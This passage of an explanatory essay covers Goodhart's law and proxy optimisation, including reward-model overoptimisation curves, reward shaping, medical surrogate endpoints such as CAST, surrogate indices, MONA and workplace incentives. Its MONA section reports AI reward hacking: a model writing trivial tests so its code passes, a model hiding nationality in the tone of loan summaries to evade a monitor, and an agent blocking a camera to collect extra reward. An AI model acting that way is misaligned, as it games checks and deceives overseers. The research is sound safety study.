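| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Proxy and quality have a correlation of 0.88, which would look excellent in any validation study. In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Expected quality rises from 0.74 for one answer to 0.84 for the best of four, because the model nearly always produces at least one A and seldom a C. It then falls to 0.58 for the best of fifty and 0.47 for the best of a hundred, because a C turns up more often and always has the highest proxy score. The errors here are small and bounded, so quality can decline even without heavy tails.

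### A proxy that leaves out something costly

The decline can also happen without randomness. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a system that improves some of the things people value and ignores the rest. Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four quantities, and the example represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of their squares at 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is extremely hard.

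Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16, and none can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention towards the proxy, total value rises until it reaches 20, with all four at 5. After that, each further gain in revenue and engagement is smaller than the loss in diversity and well-being. When the first two reach 7 and the others have fallen to 1, the total is back at 16. The system continues until diversity and well-being are zero and total value is 14.1. The proxy, which is revenue plus engagement, has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

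Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this loss can become arbitrarily large for any incomplete proxy. They assume that people want more of every attribute and that all the attributes draw on a shared limited resource. The most important other conditions are that any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable, which is typically true when each attribute has diminishing returns, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If an omitted attribute has a floor that people can live with, as in the example above, the loss is limited. The argument doesn't apply to omitted attributes that don't compete with the proxy for resources.

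Two remedies provably work within the model. The first is to make the system hold every attribute the proxy omits at its current level. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but this requires control over attributes nobody has listed. The second is to keep updating the proxy to include whatever people currently value most at the margin. This works if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Dairy breeders did something similar when they added fertility to Net Merit, about forty years after fertility began to decline.

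### The geometry of proxy rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the turning point geometrically. It describes a system's behaviour by how often the system takes each action in each situation. Every possible behaviour is then a point in a many-sided solid, and a reward is a direction to move in. The paper measures how far a proxy is from the true reward by the angle between their directions.

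Suppose, for example, that answers vary only in accuracy and padding. The true reward is 0.8 × accuracy − 0.6 × padding, but the proxy mistakenly rewards padding and is 0.8 × accuracy + 0.6 × padding. Training starts from zero and moves straight in the proxy's direction, so accuracy and padding both increase. The true reward rises too, because the angle between the true reward and the proxy is about 74 degrees, which is less than 90. When accuracy reaches its maximum of 1, padding is 0.75, the proxy is 1.25 and the true reward is 0.35. After that, only more padding can raise the proxy. When padding reaches 2, the proxy is 2.0 and the true reward has fallen to −0.4. In the breeding example, too, the correlation turned negative once the helpful variants were used up.

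The turn is visible in the proxy itself. It rose by 1 for every unit of distance before accuracy reached its limit, and by 0.6 afterwards. Karwowski and colleagues base an early-stopping rule on this. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, training should stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

Here the size is 1 and the sine of 74 degrees is 0.96, so the rule stops training as soon as accuracy reaches its limit. The rule guarantees that the true reward never peaks and then falls during training. However, someone must supply an upper bound on θ, and the guarantee holds only if the real angle is no larger than that bound.

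The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. Across 30,400 data points, ordinary training on the proxy lowered the true reward from an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of cases. Early stopping prevented every such drop, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall. It is much better suited to settings where a decline would be disastrous than to those where it would be a nuisance.

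In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a system that fully understands its environment and picks whatever outcome its proxy ranks highest. Unless the proxy carries a great deal of information about what people want, the result is worse than aimless behaviour, which is too incompetent to do much damage. But a restrained system can benefit from even a little information. For any amount, however small, there is a proxy and a degree of optimisation that together beat the best uninformed behaviour. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It assumes that there are finitely many behaviours and outcomes, and that some of the behaviours that look equally good in advance turn out better than others. It does not apply to every proxy, and it does not show how to find the right degree of optimisation.

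It is less clear how much information a fully capable system would need. Their lower bound grows with the rarity of good outcomes and with the chance that any particular outcome is out of reach. For a coding agent, they suggest terabytes per outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. Milder numbers give a much smaller bound. If the required value is 0.5, an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, and each outcome is attainable one time in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, less than most phone photos. Because this is only a lower bound, the system might still need more. The main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is hardly true of human preferences. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between them.

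### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements in 2022, using GPT-3 models far smaller than today's. Tracking quality with human judges would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" score instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized answers for the smaller models' scores, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the larger model scored those answers.

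The proxy score kept rising while the "true" score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, two formulas fitted the true score well:

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain and β the later loss. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and the gain is gone by twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the loss. The size of the language model hardly mattered, since versions with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping earlier, though the researchers warned that this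 result might depend on their settings.

The researchers note that independent normal error can't produce such a peak. They attribute it mainly to extremal effects, in which the proxy stops tracking the goal at unusual values. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better.

The "true" score was itself a proxy. The experiment measured how far one GPT-3 reward model diverged from another, so it could not detect mistakes they shared. Later tests replaced that score in different ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments as the true score. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. In *Inference-Time Reward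 Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true reward under best-of-n also rose and then collapsed.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much selection a given amount of feedback can support. The achievable gain grew roughly with

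√ min(log of the number of comparisons, KL divergence)

The formula fitted the data closely, explaining 97 to 99 percent of the variation. Moving further from the original model therefore helps only until the KL divergence reaches about the logarithm of the number of comparisons. More comparisons raise this limit very slowly, and doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take roughly a trillion. However, the theory behind the formula treats true rewards as independent normal variables, and the experiment uses a model as the judge.

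Fresh feedback also has diminishing returns. If developers train a new reward model *k* times during optimization, Gao and colleagues' formula implies an extra gain proportional to log *k*, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites later work that also found that retraining slows the divergence, but each round helps less.

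Only a few tests use a goal that doesn't come from a model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and compared its reward, the proxy, with the share of correct answers. On 84 held-out questions, accuracy fell from 50 percent at step 15 of training to 33 percent at step 45, while the reward rose. That sample is small, but the final result is clear. On 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the correlation between reward and correctness stayed near zero. Because this proxy was bad from the start, the case confirms that a reward can rise while accuracy falls, but not that a good proxy can turn bad.

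### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores have heavy tails in practice. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random text, which were ambiguous. Because random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, they then searched directly for strings that Starling would score highly. A model that produced the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is very little for a KL divergence of about 13 nats.

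Light tails in the reward suggest light tails in the error, though they don't prove it. If the error were also independent of the goal, the theorems imply that the true score should keep rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and goal are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. Padding would be an example. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models too. I find no measurement that settles this, but dependence needs fewer special assumptions, and the example with three outputs shows that it is enough to make the true score fall.

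### Whether decline is inevitable

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. It adds that the conditions for a better outcome are narrow and that nobody can tell in advance when optimising further will start to harm the goal, so developers need a fixed limit on optimisation.

Harder selection on a proxy does not always make the goal decline. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, about four cases in five showed no drop. Even an inaccurate proxy can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every output too high by the same amount. It still ranks the outputs perfectly, so selecting harder on it does not harm the goal. Drawing on earlier work, the paper lists four possible courses for the goal: steady improvement,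 a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a fall followed by a rise.

The distribution of proxy scores gives some warning that harder selection may harm the goal. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of its tail for each question and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy. This worked better than a fixed strategy on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. However, the paper's scores are bounded, so a heavy tail there means that many answers score close to the maximum, and the result does not test Kwa and colleagues' theorems. Measuring the proxy alone also cannot distinguish the two departments that both averaged 3.77.

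Whether harder selection on a proxy improves the goal depends on how the goal varies among the highest scorers. Raising a cutoff improves the average goal of the chosen candidates exactly when those at the cutoff are worse on the goal than the average of those above it. This is always true with normal, independent error. In the example with three outputs, it stops being true between A and C. The overall correlation is still 0.88 because C is too rare to affect it much.

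This can be measured by checking the true quality of a sample that deliberately includes many top scorers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives a procedure that takes proxy and true scores for a set of answers and calculates how hard to select before the true reward starts to fall. A sample of true scores can reveal this point as long as selection stays within the range the sample covers, though Maier and colleagues are right that the proxy alone does not. Harder selection eventually goes beyond that range. The university would also have to wait twenty years for its sample.

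## When an early signal can stand in for a late outcome

A twenty-year wait slows the university's improvement, much as a long breeding cycle slows a herd's. The wait also makes it harder to tell which decision produced a result. If a department is flourishing twenty years from now, the reason may be this year's hire, a later one, a large grant or a new building. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the problem of *credit assignment* and have a simple, exact account of it.

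### Credit for a late result

A reinforcement learner takes an action at each step and sometimes receives a reward. In the simplest methods, after each run, it adds up the rewards that followed each action and makes the action more likely if the total was higher than usual. Over many runs, coincidences average out, and useful actions come before high totals more often than useless ones do.

Every later step adds some chance variation to the total. Suppose a good first action raises the total by 1, and each step adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. These amounts partly cancel, so the noise in the total grows with the square root of the number of steps, from 2 after 4 steps to 20 after 400. Averaging over more runs reduces noise only by the square root of the number of runs, so the learner needs about a hundred times as many runs to detect the same effect after 400 steps as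 after 4.

Most learners therefore *discount* late rewards. At a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward counts for 0.99 of its value one step ahead, 0.98 two steps ahead, and so on. Over 500 steps, this cuts the noise in the example from about 22 to 7, where it stays however long the run continues. But it also multiplies a result that arrives at step 500 by 0.0066, shrinking it about 150-fold while the noise shrinks only about threefold. So discounting makes near consequences easier to learn but distant ones much harder.

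It can also change what the learner ought to do. Suppose a learner can reach a target in 500 steps for a reward of 100, or go round a nearby loop that pays 0.1 every 10 steps. At a discount of 0.99, the two are now worth

target: 100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66

loop: 0.1 × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + …) ≈ 0.95

So the learner circles, although it would take 10,000 steps to collect 100 that way. More training would not help, because circling is the best policy under this discount. The target would be the better choice if it were less than about 464 steps away. It would also be better at a discount of 0.999, which makes the target worth about 61 and the loop 9.9, but much more of the noise would return.

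### Bonuses for progress

Designers can reward the learner along the way instead of changing the discount. This technique, called *reward shaping*, comes from behavioural psychology. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used it to train an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride to a target a kilometre away. A beginner that acts at random will fall over long before it gets there, so a reward for arriving would teach it almost nothing.

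An obvious bonus would reward the agent for every metre it rides towards the target. But if there is no penalty for riding away, the agent can accumulate reward by riding in circles, because it gains on the half of each lap that approaches the target and loses nothing on the other half. The loop in the example above could easily come from a bonus like this, which a designer meant as a proxy for reaching the target.

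Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid the problem. The designer gives every state a number, called its *potential*, which might be higher the closer the bicycle is to the target. The bonus for each step is then

bonus = discount × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

Circling no longer earns a net reward. Without discounting, riding five metres closer adds 5, riding five metres back subtracts 5, and a full lap adds up to zero.

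With discounting, the potentials of the intermediate states still cancel, because the agent gains each state's discounted potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. The total bonus is therefore the discounted potential of the final state minus the potential of the starting state. If the target has a potential of zero, the final term is zero for an agent that arrives and shrinks to zero for an agent that never stops. Every policy then receives the same total bonus from a given starting state, so the bonuses don't change which policy is best.

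Suppose the potential is −5 at the start and rises evenly to 0 at the target. Riding straight there earns bonuses worth 5 today. Circling at the original distance earns a bonus of 0.99 × (−5) − (−5) = 0.05 at every step, which is also worth 5 today if it continues forever. But the agent that rides to the target also gets the reward for arriving, so its total is 5.66, compared with 5 for circling.

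The theorem's converse is that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to such bonuses.

The guarantee only preserves the best policy under the original reward, so any flaws in that reward remain. If the original reward had included the 0.1 per lap, the agent would still circle. The guarantee also assumes that the final term disappears. If training cuts each run short, an agent may earn more reward by ending in a high-potential state than by making slower but more useful progress.

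The theorem also doesn't promise that the learner will find the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the bonuses have the same effect on several learning algorithms as starting them with different estimates of how good each state is. The potential is in effect a first guess, which later experience can correct. Depending on how good the guess is, it may save a great deal of time or waste it.

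### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Doctors have the same problem when they test a treatment meant to prolong life. Deaths may take years to accumulate, so trials often use a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier measurement such as the size of a tumour. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is legitimate. *Informed decision‐making* explains that, under this criterion, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

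A surrogate can stand in for a late outcome only if it predicts that outcome, which is fairly easy to check, and also captures the treatment's whole effect on it. That means that among patients with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment should do no better or worse than those who did not. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

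A surrogate can mislead badly when it misses some of a treatment's effect on the outcome. Suppose 6 percent of heart patients with frequent irregular heartbeats die within a year, but only 3 percent of those with few. Without treatment, 80 percent of patients have frequent irregular beats, so 5.4 percent of all patients die. A drug cuts that 80 percent to 20 percent, which by itself would lower deaths to 3.6 percent. But the drug is also toxic and kills another 4 percent, so 7.6 percent die. Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases like this, where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment still does harm.

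Toxicity is only one way this can happen. A damaged heart might cause both the irregular beats and the deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would not save anyone, and even a small side effect would make the drug harmful. The paradox can arise even if the surrogate does cause the outcome and the drug has no side effects. A drug might reduce irregular beats in many patients for whom they are harmless and increase them in a few for whom they are deadly, so that the average number of irregular beats falls while deaths rise.

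### The CAST trial

Patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. To enter the trial, patients had to have at least six extra beats an hour and no more than mild symptoms, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

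Before the comparison began, every patient in CAST tried the drugs openly. This phase was meant to identify those who responded, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Only responders were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, without knowing which. CAST was therefore an unusually favorable test of the surrogate, because it excluded everyone whose irregular beats the drugs could not suppress.

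In April 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped giving patients two of its drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many were dying. The trial's 1991 paper reports the deaths among 1,498 patients over an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
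| All causes | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3 percent of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5 percent of those on placebo. The drugs suppressed irregular beats but more than doubled deaths from irregular heartbeat, which they were supposed to prevent. Testing of a third drug, moricizine, continued until August 1991, when it was also stopped because of excess deaths.

Because patients were assigned at random, the difference in deaths is very strong evidence that the drugs caused the extra deaths. The report could not explain how. The groups did not differ in fainting, heart failure, angina or non-fatal heart attacks, so a doctor who monitored all of these as well as the heartbeat would still have had no warning.

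### Combining several early signals

*Surrogate indices* combine many early measurements to try to forecast a late outcome more reliably. The method in *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) needs two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and their early measurements afterwards. The other follows people long enough to record both the early measurements and the late outcome, but doesn't have to include the treatment.

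Suppose a government wants to know whether smaller classes will help more pupils finish high school. It uses older records to estimate how test scores predict graduation. It might find that the graduation rate rises by 0.5 percentage points with each extra point in maths and by 0.3 with each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the forecast is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 more graduates per hundred pupils.

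The forecast is right on average under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The people who received the treatment in the experiment are comparable to those who did not, once the analysis allows for their recorded characteristics. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** This is Prentice's condition, applied to all the early measurements together. If smaller classes also make pupils more persistent, and persistence helps them graduate in ways that test scores do not reflect, the forecast will miss that benefit.
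- **Comparability.** The early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues use clickbait to show how a single surrogate can fail. If a company learns from informative advertisements that clicks predict purchases, it may conclude that a misleading advertisement with many clicks will sell a lot. Adding time spent on the website would reduce the error, because people who click on clickbait tend to leave quickly. But more measurements do not always help. In CAST, an index that added fainting and angina to the heartbeat would still have favoured the drugs.

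### Checking the forecast against the outcome

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside followed 5,445 people for nine years, over which the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set these late results aside and tried to predict them from the first few quarters, using records of 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares their index with a naive forecast that the average effect so far will last.

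| Quarters observed | Naive forecast, points | Surrogate index, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was almost exactly right, but the naive forecast was nearly double the true figure because the programme's effect faded. The index's accuracy is impressive, particularly because Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find, while the other places put more weight on training. However, the index was far too low after one quarter, and the researchers could not have known from the early data that six quarters would be enough. They propose building a library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme, so that later studies can reuse them.

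How long to wait before relying on an early signal depends on the treatment. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a company gave customers an eight-week discount. An index based on the first month produced different results from indexes based on longer periods, probably because customers had not yet reacted to the higher price that followed the discount.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) checked the method at Netflix, using tests that show different versions of the service to different users. Conclusions from the index agreed with the observed two-month results about 95 percent of the time, but its recall was 65 percent, so it missed roughly a third of the effects that the longer tests found. Agreement can be this high despite the missed effects if most tests find no clear effect, since the index then agrees with the long test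 by also finding none. The paper estimates that Netflix would need about 53 percent more two-week experiments to make the same gains. That may be worthwhile, because a company can run several two-week experiments in the time that one two-month test takes. But two months is still much shorter than the nine years in Riverside.

Researchers still need to wait for some late outcomes. Athey and colleagues show that their three assumptions, taken together, can't be tested if nobody has observed the treatment's late outcome. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of practice in industry, concludes that a company can't validate an index without some long experiments. A few are enough to test an existing index, but building one from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and many organisations have too few.

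Even a validated index that predicts the late outcomes of ordinary treatments well can fail, like any proxy under hard selection, once people use it to pick the best of hundreds. A search for high scores would find treatments like clickbait. Chatbot developers who rely on users' immediate ratings face a similar risk.

### Forecasts in place of late rewards

So far, the late outcome has been what people really wanted. In AI training, though, the late reward is often a proxy as well, and a system with time to prepare can corrupt it. *Reward hacking* is when an AI system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a camera and then breaking the rule it was used to enforce.

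Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits the early step with the later reward. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that credit. It trains the system as if the discount were zero and adds an overseer's forecast of how useful each action will turn out to be:

ordinary training: reward now + discounted later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's forecast

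The overseer, which can be a person or another model, must make the forecast without seeing what the action led to. The system can still carry out long plans, but it learns only steps that the overseer expects to be useful. The system then gains nothing by disabling the camera unless the overseer approves of it.

The Google DeepMind researchers tested this in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained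 with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

In the loan setting, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed at about the highest level that cash flow alone allows.

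In the third setting, a small grid, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and collect a reward for each of the two boxes. Under MONA, it pushed in only one box. The further ahead the researchers let the agent plan for rewards, the more often it blocked the camera.

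In the programming and loan settings, both methods received the same rewards at each step, so the difference comes from whether later rewards count towards earlier steps. But these are small tests that the researchers designed to make hacking possible, and in the programming setting they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

Hacking can return, depending on how the overseer makes its forecast. In another version of the loan test, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. This brought real outcomes back into the forecast and gave the trained model a reason to manipulate them. The model learned to influence the copy through its tone, and the hacking came back.

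### What MONA can cost

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy by looking only one step ahead if the forecast equals the true value of acting optimally from then on. If the forecast instead equals the value of continuing as an expert would, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In practice, an overseer will fail to recognise some good plans. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder. Training that relied on their forecasts would probably have discouraged that move.

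MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. A chatbot can still flatter its user in one reply, and a system can still learn to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. The researchers proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people might be unable to evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking.

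Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the original grid experiment's published data that agents with ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of cases, while those trained with MONA never did and completed the task properly 99.9 percent of the time. Heath did not rerun that experiment, but did test a new variation. The original researchers had calculated their forecast from a perfect solution, and Heath replaced it with forecasts that a simple model learned from examples. In the best of these runs, the agent never hacked the reward but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

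Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. An agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has had little chance to learn to cheat, so longer training might bring back either the performance or the cheating.

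## How targets redirect effort in firms, schools and hospitals

When an employer starts measuring and rewarding certain duties, employees, even honest ones, often shift their effort to them.

### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of how targets redirect effort. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the basic skills tested. Earlier models could not represent the opponents' concern because they gave each employee a single task, so pay could affect only how hard the employee worked.

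Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks. The first hour on either task is worth 9 to her, the second 8, and so on, so that the *h*th hour is worth 10 − *h*. Without a bonus she spends five hours on each, because moving an hour from one task to the other would replace an hour worth 5 with one worth 4.

The employer can measure only task one, and offers the worker a bonus of 4 for every hour she spends on it. The seventh hour on task one is then worth 3 + 4 = 7 to her, while a fourth hour on task two is worth 6, so she spends seven hours on task one and three on task two. With a bonus of 10, the tenth hour on task one is worth 10 and the first hour on task two only 9, so she drops task two altogether. The table shows the value of her work, excluding the bonus and assuming the employer values each hour as she does.

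| Bonus per hour | Hours on task one | Hours on task two | Value of task one | Value of task two | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 42 | 24 | 66 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

An employer who sees only task one would conclude that the bonus had worked. A bonus can help if the worker cares too little about the measured task. If task one is worth twice as much to the employer as to the worker, the total rises from 105 without a bonus to 108 with a bonus of 4, but falls to 90 with a bonus of 10.

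Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for a more general case, in which the worker can also choose how much to work in total. In simplified form, it is

best bonus = (*v*₁ − *s* × *v*₂) ÷ (1 + cost of risk)

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, and *s* is the effort the worker withdraws from task two for each extra unit she puts into task one. The cost of risk increases with the noise in the measure and with the worker's dislike of an uncertain income. Suppose both tasks are worth 10 and the measure has no noise. If the tasks don't compete, *s* is 0 and the best bonus is 10. If *s* is 0.8, the best bonus is only 2. If effort on one task makes the other easier, *s* can be negative and the best bonus can exceed 10. For example, a teacher who teaches arithmetic well may find it easier to teach reasoning.

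Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus for the part of a job that is easy to measure. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether he is careful about details. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder doesn't mind how he divides his time, so even a small bonus for punctuality would lead him to put all his effort into finishing on time. If work done without any care for details is worthless, the homeowner should pay a fixed price, even if the builder is happy to bear risk.

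This result depends on the builder doing some good work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a certain limit and need a reward only for effort beyond it. A fixed wage would get no effort from someone who worked only for a bonus. The case for weak incentives is therefore strongest in jobs that people already want to do well, such as teaching and medicine.

Real contracts fit the model fairly well. Fast-food franchisees pay at most 10 percent of their sales in royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. According to the model, this is because a franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its value, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus could neglect it at the company's expense. But this evidence only shows how companies write contracts, not that anyone moves effort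 from one task to another.

Employers can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. They can then pay the first by results and the second a fixed wage, so the bonus no longer draws effort away from the tasks that are harder to measure. This works only for tasks that two people can do separately.

### Noise and distortion

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two properties. *Risk* is the variation in the measure that the employee cannot control, called noise in earlier sections. *Distortion* is the mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and those that raise the goal.

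For someone who answers phones at a large company, the company's share price is a performance measure with little distortion but enormous noise, because almost nothing she does will move it. Her number of calls per hour is precise but distorted, because she can raise it by ending calls before solving the customer's problem. Averaging over a hundred shifts cuts the noise to about a tenth but doesn't reduce the distortion.

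Precision can make a distorted measure more harmful. In the example where both tasks are worth 10 and *s* is 0.8, suppose the employer sets the bonus as if only task one mattered. If the measure is noisy enough for the cost of risk to be 4, the employer sets a bonus of 10 ÷ 5 = 2 when the best bonus is 0.4. With a noiseless measure, the employer sets a bonus of 10 when the best bonus is 2. Noise limits the mistake by keeping the bonus smaller, much as less accurate selection would have slowed the decline in dairy cows' fertility.

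How people use a measure can also affect how distorted it is. Baker's example is a school system that gives pupils standardised tests but does not reward teachers for the results. The scores look informative partly because teachers have no reason to teach to the test. Anyone relying on past data would therefore overestimate how well the scores would work as a basis for teachers' pay.

### Surrogation

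The worker with the bonus of 10 knows that she is neglecting task two, but managers can also lose sight of the goal without noticing. Accounting researchers use the term *surrogation* for acting as though a measure were the thing it stands for. For example, a company that wants to delight its customers might track their survey scores, and its managers might then pester customers to give them a ten. Merton described something similar in officials who became attached to rules.

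*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments in which surrogation was more common among people paid on a single measure of a strategic aim than among people paid on several measures of the same aim. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) compares performance pay with fixed pay. Eighty people recruited online read about a company and made decisions as its managers, and those on performance pay surrogated significantly more. The experiment found no difference between company cultures that emphasised control and those that emphasised flexibility, but with only four groups of about twenty people, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

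Experiments with pay have a weakness as evidence of surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the goal. People who earn money by raising a measure have a good reason to concentrate on it, even if they remember what it stands for. *Surrogation*, a later study, found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even without any pay attached. It also found support for the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart.

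Besides using several measures, firms can reduce surrogation by letting managers choose the strategy. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) found that managers who had chosen the strategy surrogated less. Deliberating without choosing did not help, which surprised the researchers. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) tested more flexible measurement systems in decisions about new products. Flexibility reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and when investing in one thing meant giving up another.

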